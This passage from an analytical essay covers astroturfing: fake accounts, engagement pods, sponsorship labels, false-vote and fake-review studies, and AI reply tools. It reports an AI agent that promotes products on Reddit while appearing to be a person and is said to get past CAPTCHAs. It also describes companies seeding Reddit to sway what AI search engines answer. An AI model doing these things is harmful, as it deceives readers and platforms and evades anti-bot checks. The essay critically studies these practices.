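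| No | Yes | Yes | A singer's fan, unpaid and without her knowledge, praises her song from 30 accounts in the names of invented listeners. |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | TruHeight's contractor runs about 176 automated profiles, some of which pose as customers. |

The fan with 30 accounts is the clearest counterexample. He doesn't depend on any seller, and the singer has never heard of him, but strangers will think that 30 people love her song. The cyclist is another, because the post's claim that she carried the bag is false even though everyone can see that the company paid for it.

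The founders' case is easier to dispute, because each likes the others' products so that they will like his, and FTC staff treat a similar trade in book reviews as something to disclose. The pod may therefore be hiding a tie. But even if every founder disclosed it by beginning his launch post with "My launch club has promised to like this," the counter under the post would still add the club's likes to everyone else's.

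A better version of the single-wrong view holds that people are deceived when they mistakenly think voices are independent, whether those voices depend on a company or on one another. This covers the fan's 30 listeners and the pod as well as the free knife. It doesn't cover the cyclist, because readers who see the word "ad" know she isn't independent but mistakenly think she used the bag. Hidden ties and inflated numbers therefore probably share an underlying wrong, while invented experience is a separate one. Someone deciding what to post should still treat all three separately, because they need different remedies.

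For *Inauthentic Authenticity*, Alloing, Fournier and colleagues (2026) collected 2,120 scholarly articles that mentioned astroturfing. Only 41 named it in the title and dealt with nothing else. Alloing and colleagues concluded that scholars do not agree on a definition, and they sort astroturfing along two scales. The first runs from sincere sponsors, who are open about their role, to insincere ones. The second runs from authentic publics to inauthentic ones, such as fake accounts or people paid to take part.

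Friends of Glass presents itself as a movement of European citizens who favor glass bottles, but a public relations agency runs it for the glass-bottle industry. Its sponsor is insincere but its public is authentic, because its supporters are real people who don't know who is behind it. Amazon's campaign against unionization was the reverse, since Amazon's role was plain but the tweets only supposedly came from its employees. In 2014, Bell Canada encouraged its staff to support its new apps in app stores. It did badly on both scales, because it hid its role and its employees were not quite an ordinary public, and it was later fined.

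The scales capture differences of degree that a yes-or-no table misses. A Bell employee who uses the app is much closer to an ordinary customer than a bot is. But neither scale measures the number of supporters, even though Alloing and colleagues found wide agreement that astroturfing makes support look larger than it is. The twelve founders would land close to a genuine grassroots movement, since they are real and have no hidden sponsor. A customer who discloses that she received $20 would land on the inauthentic side with the bots, although her disclosure corrects much of what readers would otherwise get wrong. The scales are more useful for describing a campaign than for working out how to fix it.

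### What a label would have to say

A label can usually repair hidden sponsorship because the missing fact fits in a sentence. Friends of Glass could add "run for the makers of glass bottles" to its page, and its supporters could then decide whether to stay.

An honest label on the cyclist's post would have to say that nobody carried the bag, which would withdraw her testimony. The labels "Ad" and "AI-generated" only disclose who paid and how the company made the picture, so a viewer could believe both and still assume that the script came from a real customer.

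Disclosure can partly repair misleading numbers. A pod member can write "I'm in her launch club" in a comment but can't add that to a like, because the like counter shows only a total. The founder could write under her post that twelve of the likes came from her club, and careful readers could subtract them.

Disclosure lets readers subtract the pod's comments from the total, but it doesn't undo the extra reach those comments gave the post. On the invented platform described earlier, five pod comments raised a post's responses from five to 60. If the post's author discloses the pod's five comments, readers will credit him with the other 55 responses. Those came from real people, but an equally good post without a pod would have received only five. To repair this, the platform would have to ignore the pod's comments when it ranks posts.

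### What labels do to readers

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) provides the broadest evidence on sponsorship labels. It combines 61 papers that compared sponsored content, ranging from product placement on television to blogs, with and without a disclosure. The papers include 57 data sets and 278,791 participants.

Labels helped people recognize advertising. The correlation was 0.255, roughly what would result if 63% of people who got a label recognized the advertising and 37% of the others did. To a lesser extent, labels also lowered people's opinion of the brand (−0.108) and the credibility of the message or its source (−0.132). Their effect on people's intention to buy the product or otherwise favor the brand (−0.023) was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

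People can learn that a post is an advertisement and reasonably decide that they want the product anyway, so the last figure doesn't prove that labels don't matter. The studies measured what people thought and intended, so they can't show whether labels prevented any bad purchases.

Labels that included the word "advertising" were more strongly correlated with recognizing advertising (0.418) than other labels were (0.204). They also had almost no effect on credibility, although only six of the 82 credibility results came from them, so a marketer may lose little credibility by using a plain label. Age mattered even more. Labels helped adults recognize advertising (0.300) but did almost nothing for children and adolescents (0.019), so a seller with a young audience can't count on a label that works for adults.

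### Many people miss the label

For *This Post Is Sponsored* (2017), Boerman, Willemsen and Van der Aa showed 409 people in the Netherlands a Facebook feed with a post picturing the footballer David Beckham drinking from a cup marked with the coffee brand Illy. The post came from either Beckham or Illy, with or without Facebook's "Sponsored" label. Of the 225 people whose feed included the label, 133 (59%) did not recognize it when shown it afterwards.

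The participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that the post was advertising. The average was 6.10 among people who remembered the label, 5.34 among those who missed it, and 5.52 among those whose post had no label and who correctly said so. The label therefore seems to have had no effect on people who missed it.

The researchers left the 133 people out of their main analysis because they wanted to know what a label does once people notice it, but a marketer's label has to work on everyone who sees the post. With everyone included, the averages are about 5.65 with the label and 5.52 without it, a difference of 0.13 points. The label might do more on a less obvious post, since a celebrity holding a branded cup already looks like an advertisement.

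People might also have seen the label and forgotten it, and eye tracking can help check this. In *Invisible transparency*, a study of political advertisements on Facebook with 177 participants, most people never looked directly at the disclaimer, however prominent it was. Still, people recognized the advertising less often with Facebook's less prominent disclaimers. *Using eye tracking to understand the effects of brand placement disclosure types* (2015), an experiment with 149 participants, found that on television a sentence combined with a logo worked best and a logo alone worked worst.

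Instagram's label works better than these results might suggest. Boerman (2020), in *The effects of the standardized Instagram disclosure for micro- and meso-influencers*, tested "Paid partnership with [brand]" on 192 people and found that it made them more likely to recognize the advertising but didn't weaken their sense of a personal relationship with the influencer. This is a problem for critics such as Kennett and Matthews, who object to marketing that exploits friendship, because followers may learn about the money and still trust the influencer like a friend. But such feelings build up over months, and one post in an experiment may be too little to change them.

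A label does little good when most people overlook it. A reader who misses the label on praise from the reviewer who gets free bags will put the chance that the bag is good at 80%, as if he had disclosed nothing, instead of about 53%. Marketers can reduce this problem by opening the post with the disclosure, where it is harder to skip. They have less excuse for relying on a small gray badge if they know their audience doesn't see it.

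### Labels on invented people

These experiments mostly concern disclosures of who paid, so they provide little evidence on whether a label can correct a false belief about who is speaking. The Advertising Research Foundation's *When Virtual Influencers Disclose Sponsorships* (2025) comes closer. It summarizes a study of more than 48,000 comments on Instagram posts by Lil Miquela, a virtual influencer. Comments were more positive on posts that disclosed sponsorship.

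This is mildly encouraging for brands that use labeled characters, though the study compared existing posts, and Lil Miquela's sponsored posts may have differed from the rest in other ways. It also tested sponsorship labels on a famous character, and many of her followers presumably know she isn't real. But viewers who see an unknown AI-generated "customer" may need to know that she is invented more than they need to know who paid for the ad.

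### Whether disclosure makes advice worse

The experiments hold the post constant and add a label. Outside the laboratory, influencers can respond to a disclosure rule by changing what they post, and some economists think influencers may post more advertising.

Suppose followers see 100 posts, of which 30 are paid and none are labeled. Any post has a 30% chance of being an ad. A new rule then leads influencers to label 20 of the 30. Ten of the 80 unlabeled posts are still ads, so the chance that an unlabeled post is an ad falls to 12.5%. Followers now have good reason to trust unlabeled posts more, so a hidden ad becomes more valuable. Labeled ads become less valuable, because followers prefer unpaid posts. Influencers may post more ads or fewer, depending on which effect is larger.

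*The Effects of Advertising Disclosure Regulations on Social Media* (Ershov and Mitchell, 2025) tested the effect of disclosure rules by comparing how posting changed in Germany and Spain. German media authorities clarified in October 2016 that disclosure rules applied to social media, and fines followed in 2017. Spain had no such rules. Disclosure became much more common in Germany, but sponsored content also rose by 12%, and followers saw a larger share of undisclosed ads. In Rotman Insights Hub's *When ad transparency backfires*, Mitchell said the proportion of unlabeled posts that were probably sponsored went up by 10%.

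The result depends on software that classified unlabeled posts as ads using either keywords, such as brand names, or similarity to labeled ads. In their 2021 working paper, which matched about 600 influencers in each country, Ershov and Mitchell found that the sponsored share of posts rose by 3 to 7 percentage points, depending on the method. But if the rules made German influencers name brands more openly, the software could have counted a change in wording as an increase in advertising.

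German influencers also received fewer likes and comments after the rules, which Ershov and Mitchell take as a sign that followers were worse off. The working paper found that likes fell on ordinary posts but not on undisclosed ads. This is hard to explain as followers using the labels to skip ads, and it suggests that honest influencers bore some of the harm.

Influencers will be more tempted to hide ads if labels cost them attention, and the evidence on this conflicts:

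- *Influencer Self-Disclosure Practices on Instagram* (2024), which covers several countries, found that sponsored posts got less engagement on average but that disclosing them properly did not reduce it further.
- Data from an influencer trade body and the analytics company HypeAuditor, reported in MediaCat's *Study: Disclosure doesn't damage social media ads*, showed more likes and comments on posts tagged #ad than on commercial posts without the tag. The trade body has an interest in making disclosure look painless.
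- *Regulatory warnings and endorsement disclosures on social media* followed nearly 150,000 Instagram posts over six years and found that influencers who received FTC notices disclosed more and then lost engagement. Influencers who received no notice also disclosed more.

The study of FTC notices is probably the best guide to what influencers lose by disclosing, because it measures changes around a specific event. The other two compare posts that influencers chose to label with posts they didn't, and more popular influencers may also be more careful. But a public warning could drive away followers by itself.

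Disclosure may also encourage worse advice. A reviewer who has written "they sent me this for free" may feel he can exaggerate because he has warned readers. The German data measure how often influencers advertised, not whether individual recommendations became less honest.

Economic theory gives some support to the worry. In Mitchell's 2021 model, which the working paper describes, an influencer earns followers' trust with honest posts and then makes money from that trust through ads. If disclosure makes ads less profitable, trust is worth less to her and she has less reason to post honestly. But the working paper also describes a model by Pei and Mayzlin in which the market for recommendations can't function without a credible commitment about what is an endorsement, such as an FTC rule. Neither model justifies an individual marketer in hiding a payment. If a reviewer discloses his payment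 but exaggerates, the remedy is to stop the exaggeration. Hiding the payment would only make readers believe him more.

The objection is more serious for regulators, since readers can already infer so little from a missing label. Ershov, He and Seiler estimate in a 2025 draft of their Twitter study that 82% of sponsored posts were undisclosed, even under their most cautious classification. Mitchell would let brands choose whether to join a disclosure scheme. Members would have to label their ads, and everyone else could avoid fines by declaring that they don't follow the standard. He acknowledges that nobody has studied this in practice. The scheme would make a missing label on a member's post much more informative, but only to readers who noticed which accounts had joined.

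### Evidence that would settle the matter

Researchers could test the licensing objection by giving reviewers free backpacks that a laboratory had already rated good or bad, and randomly assigning half of the reviewers to disclose the gift. If those reviewers praised more of the bad bags, disclosure would be making advice worse. The researchers could then let shoppers read the reviews and spend their own money, and count how many bought a bad bag, including those who never noticed a disclosure. If disclosure led to fewer bad purchases overall, it would be worth having even if it made some reviewers less careful.

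A similar experiment could test whether the invented cyclist is a separate problem from the undisclosed sponsor. Researchers would show viewers the same testimonial from either a real customer or an invented one, with the invented customer's post labeled as an ad, as AI-generated, as both or as neither. They would then ask viewers whether they thought anyone had actually used the bag. If the "ad" label alone made viewers disregard the invented three weeks of rain, disclosing the sponsor would also repair the false identity, and the single-wrong view would be much stronger. If viewers disregarded the cyclist's story only when the label said "AI-generated", labels could still repair the false identity, but sellers would need a second label.

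To test the effect of inflated numbers, a platform could show one group of users the ordinary like count and a second group a count without the pod's likes, while keeping the ranking the same for both. For a third group, it could remove the pod's likes from both the count and the ranking. Comparing the groups would show how much of the pod's advantage came from the number people saw and how much from where the post appeared.

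## Whether manufactured support changes what people choose

Fake likes and staged comments matter much less if nobody acts on them. Defenders of fake fans think the tactic has little effect, because listeners keep only the songs they enjoy. Critics think early signs of popularity steer people towards songs and products they wouldn't otherwise have chosen. Researchers have tested parts of these claims by running artificial music markets, planting false votes on real websites, and tracking products whose sellers bought reviews.

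### Songs in parallel markets

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) had 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a website for teenagers, choose among 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero. They measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who saw no counts.

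Different songs became hits in different worlds, whereas each song would have done about equally well in every world if people had ignored the counts. In all eight worlds, downloads were also spread more unequally across songs than among people who saw no counts. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity rather than in a random grid. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

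These counts were true, so the experiment shows only that people respond to popularity they can see. *Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) tested false popularity by inverting the real ranking in an experiment with 12,207 participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The experiment closely resembles trend simulation, although inverting a whole chart is a much bigger intervention than a label can make for one song.

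### One false vote

Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested a much smaller manipulation, a single false vote. Over five months, according to MIT News, they randomly altered ratings in a sample of 101,281 comments on an unnamed news site. A comment with a false up-vote was 32% more likely than an untouched one to get a favorable rating from the next person who saw it, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. That is one extra point for a comment that would otherwise have scored four.

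The false vote seems to have changed some people's opinions as well as attracting more voters. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the researchers followed the same users over time, which let them check whether false up-votes attracted people who were generous with up-votes anyway. They found little sign of this, and among similar users, the share of votes that were positive changed. This weakens the argument that the false vote just drew attention, as an advertisement does, and left readers to judge for themselves.

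Suppose two equally good songs have one download each, and every new listener picks a song with a probability equal to its share of downloads so far. A marketer then adds one false download to the first song, giving it two of the three. Its expected share stays at two-thirds however many listeners follow, because each choice, on average, preserves the existing split. If half of the listeners instead ignore the counts and are equally likely to pick either song, the first song's expected share falls to about 53% after 100 listeners and keeps moving towards 50%.

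The correction can be stronger when one option is better. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* explains how this could happen. Some people choose the better option despite the crowd, which gives later people a reason to choose it too. The better option can then eventually take the lead. A false lead should therefore last longest where few people judge for themselves.

False down-votes on the news site attracted more down-votes, but also enough extra up-votes to cancel them out. Aral attributes this to people being more skeptical of negative opinions and more inclined to correct them. Duncan Watts, who wasn't involved in the study, suggested that friends may have stepped in, and wondered whether the site had a general bias towards positive votes.

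Reddit users didn't correct false down-votes in the same way. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) gave random posts and comments one up-vote, one down-vote or no vote, and checked their scores four days later. The table compares the two studies.

| Where the false vote went | Sample | Final score after a false up-vote | Final score after a false down-vote |
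|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on the unnamed news site | 101,281 | 25% higher | No clear change |
| Reddit posts | 93,019 | 11% higher | 5% lower |
| Reddit comments | 96,486 | No clear change | 37% lower |

A likely reason for the difference is that Reddit ranks comments by their votes, while the news site ordered them by time. An early down-vote on Reddit pushes a comment down the page, where fewer people see it and can offset the vote. If this explanation is right, a seller could damage a competitor on such a site with very few false votes. However, the averages are uncertain because a few items collect enormous scores. Some of Glenski and Weninger's other tests also suggested that up-votes helped comments too.

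Glenski and Weninger also mention a survey in which Reddit users said social influence had little effect on how they voted. People's confidence that they can ignore the crowd is therefore weak evidence that they actually ignore it.

### Bought reviews

Someone who buys a humidifier because of its reviews can lose money, unlike someone who casts a misplaced vote. For *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) sent research assistants into private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited people to buy a product and give it five stars. Sellers usually refunded the price once the review appeared, and for about 15% of products they also paid a commission, averaging $6.24. The assistants found roughly 1,500 products promoted this way.

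After sellers began recruiting reviewers, the number of reviews per week roughly doubled and sales rose. But many sellers also cut prices and advertised more at the same time, so this doesn't prove that the reviews increased sales. To separate the causes, Sherry He and colleagues used Amazon's mass deletion of reviews in mid-March 2020. They compared 74 products whose sellers had begun recruiting around then and gained few reviews from it with 1,307 products whose sellers had begun at other times.

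The reviews substantially improved the other products' sales rank, in which the best seller is number 1. Relative to the unlucky 74, their rank number fell by about 31%, so a product otherwise ranked 10,000th would rank about 6,900th. The draft gives the fall as 45.5%, but its estimate is −0.375 on a logarithmic scale, which converts to 31%. Paid reviewers have to buy the product, which adds to its sales, but sellers in both groups recruited such buyers, so this effect should at least partly cancel out.

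The comparison group is small, and the deletion coincided with the start of the pandemic, when demand for many goods changed abruptly. The estimate accounts for shocks that affected all products in a given week, but not for a sudden surge in demand for one type of product. But when the researchers reran the analysis as if the deletion had happened four weeks earlier or later, the effect disappeared, which makes a fluke less likely.

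The gains were mostly temporary. Average ratings returned to their earlier level within two to four weeks, and sales fell once recruiting stopped. New products with few reviews had a larger initial increase in sales and a similar drop afterwards. This weakens the argument that unknown sellers need fake support only to get started. Among products listed for less than 60 days when recruiting began, more than 20% of ratings were one-star two months after it ended.

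Some of the rise in one-star ratings occurs because the paid five-star reviews stop. If two of ten real customers leave one star each week, and ten paid reviewers leave five stars, the one-star share is 10%. It rises to 20% when the seller stops paying, even if real customers are just as happy as before. But this effect can't explain why average ratings also ended up lower than when sellers began recruiting reviewers. The likelier explanation is that the paid reviews had led people to buy products that then disappointed them.

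For *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (2023), Akesson, Hahn and colleagues ran an online shopping experiment with a nationally representative sample of 10,000 people in the UK, who were given a reason to choose as they really would. Fake reviews made people more likely to pick lower-quality products. The researchers estimate the loss at about 12 cents for every dollar spent.

Educating participants about the problem reduced the loss by 44%, but they still lost about 7 cents per dollar. Fake reviews had less effect on people who already distrusted reviews, which fits the defenders' claim that audiences can discount what they read. But fake reviews had more effect on people who often shopped online, who may rely on reviews more and evidently hadn't learned from experience to spot the fakes.

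AI-written text probably lowers the cost of fake Amazon reviews less than the cost of fake social media comments. For the sellers in the Facebook groups, the main cost was refunding the product, and a chatbot can't reduce that. Nobody has to buy anything to comment on TikTok, so writing the comments and running the accounts make up much more of the cost. Software like the kind TruHeight's contractor used can do most of that work. Cheaper comments could mean many more of them, but readers may also become more suspicious, so the effects measured in 2020 could be smaller or larger than today's.

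### Staged trends and lasting audiences

There is much less evidence about campaigns like the one Chaotic Good ran for Geese. Levin, writing for the music analytics company Chartmetric, looked for signs of the agency's influence in public data. TikTok comments, where such a campaign should be easiest to detect, were inconclusive. Geese had a high but not overwhelming number of comments for a band with 77,800 followers, and Wet Leg, another client, had an average number.

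The listening figures don't show an artificial hit either. Geese had 1.46 million monthly listeners on Spotify, and their biggest song had just over 30 million streams, while Dominic Fike's "Babydoll", which was going viral at the time, gained about a billion in a year. Yet 22 of the 28 dates on Geese's tour had sold out by July 23. Three Los Angeles shows accounted for 10,500 tickets.

Levin infers that the band has a fairly small audience that is willing to spend money. That seems right, and it counts against the idea that most Geese fans were fake. But it doesn't show how the real fans found the band. Someone who bought a ticket in July may have first heard of Geese from a friend, a critic or a contractor's fan page. If it was the fan page, the deception helped create a lasting audience.

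Comparing the band's figures before and after the campaign might help, but outsiders don't know when the campaign started or stopped, or what each client bought. Levin points out that a major artist who paid $50 to promote one post would still appear on the client list.

The agency has this information, but its claims of success are weak evidence. Suppose 100 acts hire an agency and ten become popular, but nine of those would have become popular anyway. The agency can advertise ten success stories when its work produced only one. After a scandal, it has an incentive to say instead that it did very little.

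Failed campaigns are no easier to interpret than successful ones. Billboard's Kristin Robinson says most campaigns fail, but they may still be effective. If campaigns raise a song's chance of taking off from 1% to 3%, 97% of them will fail even though each one triples its song's chances. Measuring the effect requires knowing how similar songs did without a campaign.

False popularity may also last longer for songs than for products on Amazon. A buyer whose humidifier breaks can leave a one-star review that warns the next buyer, but a listener who finds a song dull usually just scrolls on, leaving the inflated count unchanged. In Salganik and Watts' inverted market, false popularity lasted for most songs.

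### Buyers, competitors and trust

Even if manufactured support changes people's choices, it doesn't necessarily leave anyone worse off. The false-vote experiments measured scores, so they show that people's judgments changed, but not that the change harmed anyone. In the music markets, a participant who downloaded a slightly worse song lost a few minutes at most.

The evidence of harm to buyers comes mainly from the shopping experiment, in which participants ended up with worse products. He and colleagues add indirect evidence from the wording of one-star reviews. They trained software on 5,000 such reviews from before the fake-review campaigns and 5,000 from afterwards. The later reviews more often contained terms such as "broke", "stop work" and "waste money", while the earlier ones more often mentioned features of a particular product, such as a milk frother. The software told the two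 groups apart only 61% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing, so the difference is real but modest.

Harm to honest competitors is harder to measure. Sales ranks aren't a reliable guide, because one product's rise pushes others down the list even if they sell as many units as before. In *Misinformation and Mistrust*, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024) used a model of demand on Amazon to simulate the market under different policies. They combined data on products whose sellers bought fake reviews with a survey asking shoppers how common they thought such reviews were. In their simulations, fake reviews shifted sales from honest sellers to dishonest ones and left consumers worse off.

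The model also separates the harm of being fooled by a fake review, which may lead a shopper to buy a bad product, from the harm of distrusting every review, which may lead them to pass over a good one. *Misinformation and Mistrust* attributes most of the consumers' losses to being fooled. This counts against the view that audiences already discount what they see, because if they discounted it enough, more of the loss would come from excessive suspicion.

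Gandhi and colleagues note that both false information and mistrust can increase price competition, which may benefit consumers. Sellers presumably find it harder to charge extra for a good rating when ratings mean less. Their simulations still show a net loss to consumers, but that result depends on assumptions about how shoppers form beliefs. The simulations also model Amazon, so they don't show how much trust people would lose in TikTok comments.

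### How far the results apply to pods and staged comments

The false-vote experiments probably apply to pods better than the review studies do. A like from a pod resembles an up-vote, since both add to a visible count and can improve a post's position. Pods usually supply more than one like, so a pod could have a larger effect than the experiments found. But the experiments involved random posts and comments, while pod members promote their own work to followers who already know them.

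The effect also varied by subject. On the news site, false up-votes attracted more up-votes for comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not on economics, IT, "fun" or general news. Nobody has a convincing explanation for this pattern, so the 25% figure may not apply to a post about backpacks.

Unlike votes, staged comments give readers an opinion and sometimes a reason for it. Someone who reads "The drummer carries this whole album" knows what to listen for. In that respect staged comments are more like fake reviews, which can sell products. But people read reviews when they are deciding whether to spend money, and most people who read a comment about a band aren't about to buy anything. A staged comment may therefore affect what people say about a band more than whether they buy a ticket. The evidence makes it very likely that staged comments sometimes work, but it doesn't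 provide a reliable estimate of how well.

A streaming service could test whether staged comments change what people listen to. It would recruit volunteers for a study of how people discover music and explain the details to them afterwards. It would give several thousand new songs the same extra exposure in the volunteers' feeds. A third would have no added comments, a third would have staged comments labeled as paid, and a third would have the same comments without the label. If songs with unlabeled comments did better than songs with no added comments, the comments would have an effect beyond that of the exposure. If they also did better than songs with labeled comments, listeners' false belief about who wrote the comments would be part of the reason.

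The service should check after three months whether volunteers still play the songs, since a brief spike in plays wouldn't show that staging a trend can create a lasting audience. It should also count plays of competing songs and ask volunteers how much they trust genuine comments after they learn that others were staged.

The study would have to be large because few songs succeed. If 2% of songs succeed without staged comments and 4% succeed with them, the study would need about 1,100 songs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. An agency could run campaigns for all 50 of its clients and still not know whether they had made a difference.

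## Whether automating replies is itself deceptive

Software can now find the right conversations and write replies that fit them, which is much of the work of staging comments. But a seller can use the same software to reply under their own name. If the replies are true and useful, it isn't obvious that automating them deceives anyone.

### How reply tools work

A reply tool searches for posts containing certain keywords, has a language model write an answer that mentions the product, and posts it. 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google* described an early example, ReplyGuy, in 2024. Customers entered a company name and web address, and the tool suggested keywords and began replying on Reddit and Twitter (now X). By default it used its own "pool of high quality Twitter and Reddit accounts", but customers could connect their own account to reply from a brand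 page. Reddit told 404 Media that it would treat such replies as spam or content manipulation, and it had already banned most of the accounts that ReplyGuy's creator showed off as examples.

In January 2025, the startup Astral demonstrated an agent that automates replies by operating a web browser. Gizmodo's *Oh No, This Startup Is Using AI Agents to Flood Reddit* describes a video in which the agent logs into Reddit, opens a forum for product managers, searches for "user research" and writes a reply that Astral's founder, Savannah Feder, said promotes the product "without sounding too sales-y". Feder explained that Astral uses a browser because social media sites restrict automation through their APIs, the official channels programs use to read and post. She also said the agent could get past CAPTCHAs, the tests websites use to keep programs out.

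Some tools have had to stop posting unsolicited replies. Ordinal, which helps companies post on X, tells customers that it can now comment from an account only if the account wrote the original post, or if the post tags the account or quotes one of its posts. Other firms, such as RedRover, now write for chatbots as well as people, according to 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*.

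### What a reply implies

Defenders say that a true, useful reply with the seller's name on it is honest even if software wrote it. Onpiste's *Reddit AI Automation Ethics*, a vendor's blog post, similarly distinguishes helpful automation from manipulative automation. Someone who asks which invoicing program handles both euros and dollars wants the right answer, and software may supply it sooner than a busy founder would. Companies have also sent customers template answers for decades without anyone feeling deceived.

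Critics reply that an answer in a conversation differs from an advertisement because it is addressed to a particular person. It implies that someone read that person's question and cares whether the answer helps. Social Media Today reports that Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, wants users to "know when you're talking to a person and when you're not".

The critics' point about reading the question matters because it affects how far people can trust a recommendation. Suppose that 100 people ask about invoicing software and one program suits 20 of them. A founder who reads every question recommends it to those 20 and, because he overrates it, to five others. The program then suits 80% of the people he recommends it to. If a tool recommends it to all 100 because they used the word "invoicing", it suits only 20% of them. Someone who gets the automated reply and thinks the founder read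 her question will be much too confident that the program suits her, even though she knows he is selling it.

A better tool could fix this. If the language model reads each question as carefully as the founder and picks the same 25 people, its recommendations are as good as his. The only false belief left is that a person took the trouble to answer. That hardly matters to someone asking whether a program exports spreadsheets, but it could matter a great deal to someone who writes that her business is failing and gets a warm reply from what she takes to be another business owner.

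### Four ways to post the same reply

Suppose the reply is true and reads, "This program handles both euros and dollars, and the free plan covers 20 invoices a month."

If a reply comes from a brand account labeled as automated, readers know who is selling and that software wrote it, so they have no reason to think a person considered their problem. The account could still mislead them by claiming to have used the program it promotes, but automating the reply adds no deception.

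A founder can also let software find the question and draft the reply, then read both and approve the reply before it appears under his name. This is ordinary ghostwriting, and it is honest as long as he says he makes the program he is promoting. Readers correctly believe that he considered the question. But a founder who approves 200 drafts in ten minutes spends three seconds on each, which isn't long enough to read the questions.

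Automating replies becomes deceptive when the software posts as the founder and nobody checks what it writes. Readers know about his financial interest but wrongly believe that he read their question and thought the program suited it. Whether this false belief is material depends on the reply. A bare statement about currencies is just as reliable without him, but "I think this would work well for you" reports a judgment he never made. The problem gets worse if the asker responds with details of her business and the software keeps replying as him. He could fix this by labeling each post "automated reply", which would make his account much like the labeled brand account.

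Finally, the software can post from accounts that pose as satisfied users, as TruHeight's bots did. These replies are deceptive, but they would deceive readers just as much if people typed them by hand, and automation mainly makes them less work to produce.

### What X and Reddit allow

X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, forbid automated replies sent merely because a post contains a keyword. The recipient must first have asked for contact or clearly shown that she wants it, for example by replying to the account. Following the account isn't enough. The sender may post only one automated reply per interaction and must offer an easy way to opt out. Anyone who wants to run an AI reply bot needs X's written approval first. X also tells developers to put an "Automated" label on the bot's profile and name its operator in the bio.

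On February 23, 2026, X began enforcing part of this through its software. A program can now reply through the API only if the original poster mentions the program's account or quotes one of its posts, PiunikaWeb (2026) reports. OpenTweet, which sells a posting tool, says this limit doesn't affect customers with enterprise access. Their software may therefore be able to send replies that the written rules still forbid, so a marketing agent shouldn't assume a reply is allowed just because X accepted it.

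Reddit is more relaxed about unsolicited replies. Blotato (2026), a vendor that compared the rules of ten platforms, found that Reddit doesn't require the recipient to do anything first, but requires automated accounts to register for an "[App]" label. The labels began appearing on profiles on March 31, 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Accounts that Reddit suspects of being bots must prove that a human runs them, but that person can stay pseudonymous. Powered by AI's *Reddit takes on the bots with new ‘human verification’ requirements* (2026) explains that Reddit's policies don't forbid writing posts with AI, but individual communities can set stricter rules.

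The table applies these rules to replies that nobody requested.

| Who appears to reply | Does it deceive? | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A labeled brand account | No | Forbidden | Allowed with an [App] label, unless it amounts to spam or the community forbids it |
| The founder, who approves each draft | No, if he reads the question | Probably allowed if he posts it himself | Allowed, unless it amounts to spam or the community forbids it |
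| The founder, but nobody checks | Yes, if readers rely on his judgment | Forbidden | Forbidden without an [App] label |
| Invented users | Yes | Forbidden | Forbidden |

### Breaking a rule and deceiving someone

Many of these rules are meant to prevent nuisance, which is a different problem from deception. Before X's change, bots posted repetitive replies seconds after a popular post appeared. A thousand truthful, labeled replies could make a forum unpleasant to read without misleading anyone, and that is a good reason to ban them.

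Suppose a company recalls a bicycle helmet because the strap can snap. A bot labeled as automated searches X for people who mention the helmet and tells them how to get a refund. The bot deceives nobody and may help some riders avoid an injury, but it breaks X's rule against replies based on keyword searches alone. X may reasonably keep the rule, because makers of other bots would probably claim any exception for helpful ones.

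Suppose a founder sees a question on Reddit and pastes in a chatbot's reply: "I make this program. I spent the weekend thinking about your problem, and I'm sure it will work for you." He actually spent ten seconds, so he deceives the person who asked. Yet he doesn't seem to break any of Reddit's rules on automation, because he is a real person posting once from his own account, he discloses his financial interest, and the community allows AI-written text.

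A platform's rules can also affect what readers believe. Once Reddit users learn that automated accounts carry an [App] label, they have more reason to assume that an account without one belongs to a person, so an unlabeled bot is more misleading than it was before the rule existed. An agent that gets past a CAPTCHA deceives the company running the site, even if everything the agent then posts is true and signed, because the company takes a correct answer as a sign that a human is present.

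### Posts written for chatbots

Chatbots may repeat what they find on Reddit, which gives marketers a newer reason to post there. OpenAI and Google have deals to use Reddit's content, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026). EMARKETER's *Reddit’s GEO crackdown could raise the stakes for AI visibility strategies* cites an estimate by the marketing software company Semrush that Reddit appears in 11.3% of answers from ChatGPT Search, Perplexity and Google AI Mode, more than any other site.

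In late May 2026, the moderators of r/Biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and experimental drugs, stopped accepting new standalone posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They said companies were using the community to influence AI search engines (Koebler, *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, 2026). Members could still discuss the subjects in weekly threads, according to Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* (2026). PYMNTS's *Fake Reddit Posts Are Hijacking What AI Tells You* reports that the community has roughly 830,000 members and that some promoters used accounts with long posting histories or paid real people to post. A moderator worried about punishing members who weren't doing anything malicious, and the restriction did prevent those members from starting their own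 threads about peptides.

In an example the moderator gave 404 Media, someone posted screenshots from a dose-tracking app and asked for advice about high cholesterol. After people commented, the poster added a link, "since people keep asking this is the app I'm using". The moderator believes the app's creators wrote the post and used bots for some of the comments. If so, members spent time giving medical advice in reply to an advertisement.

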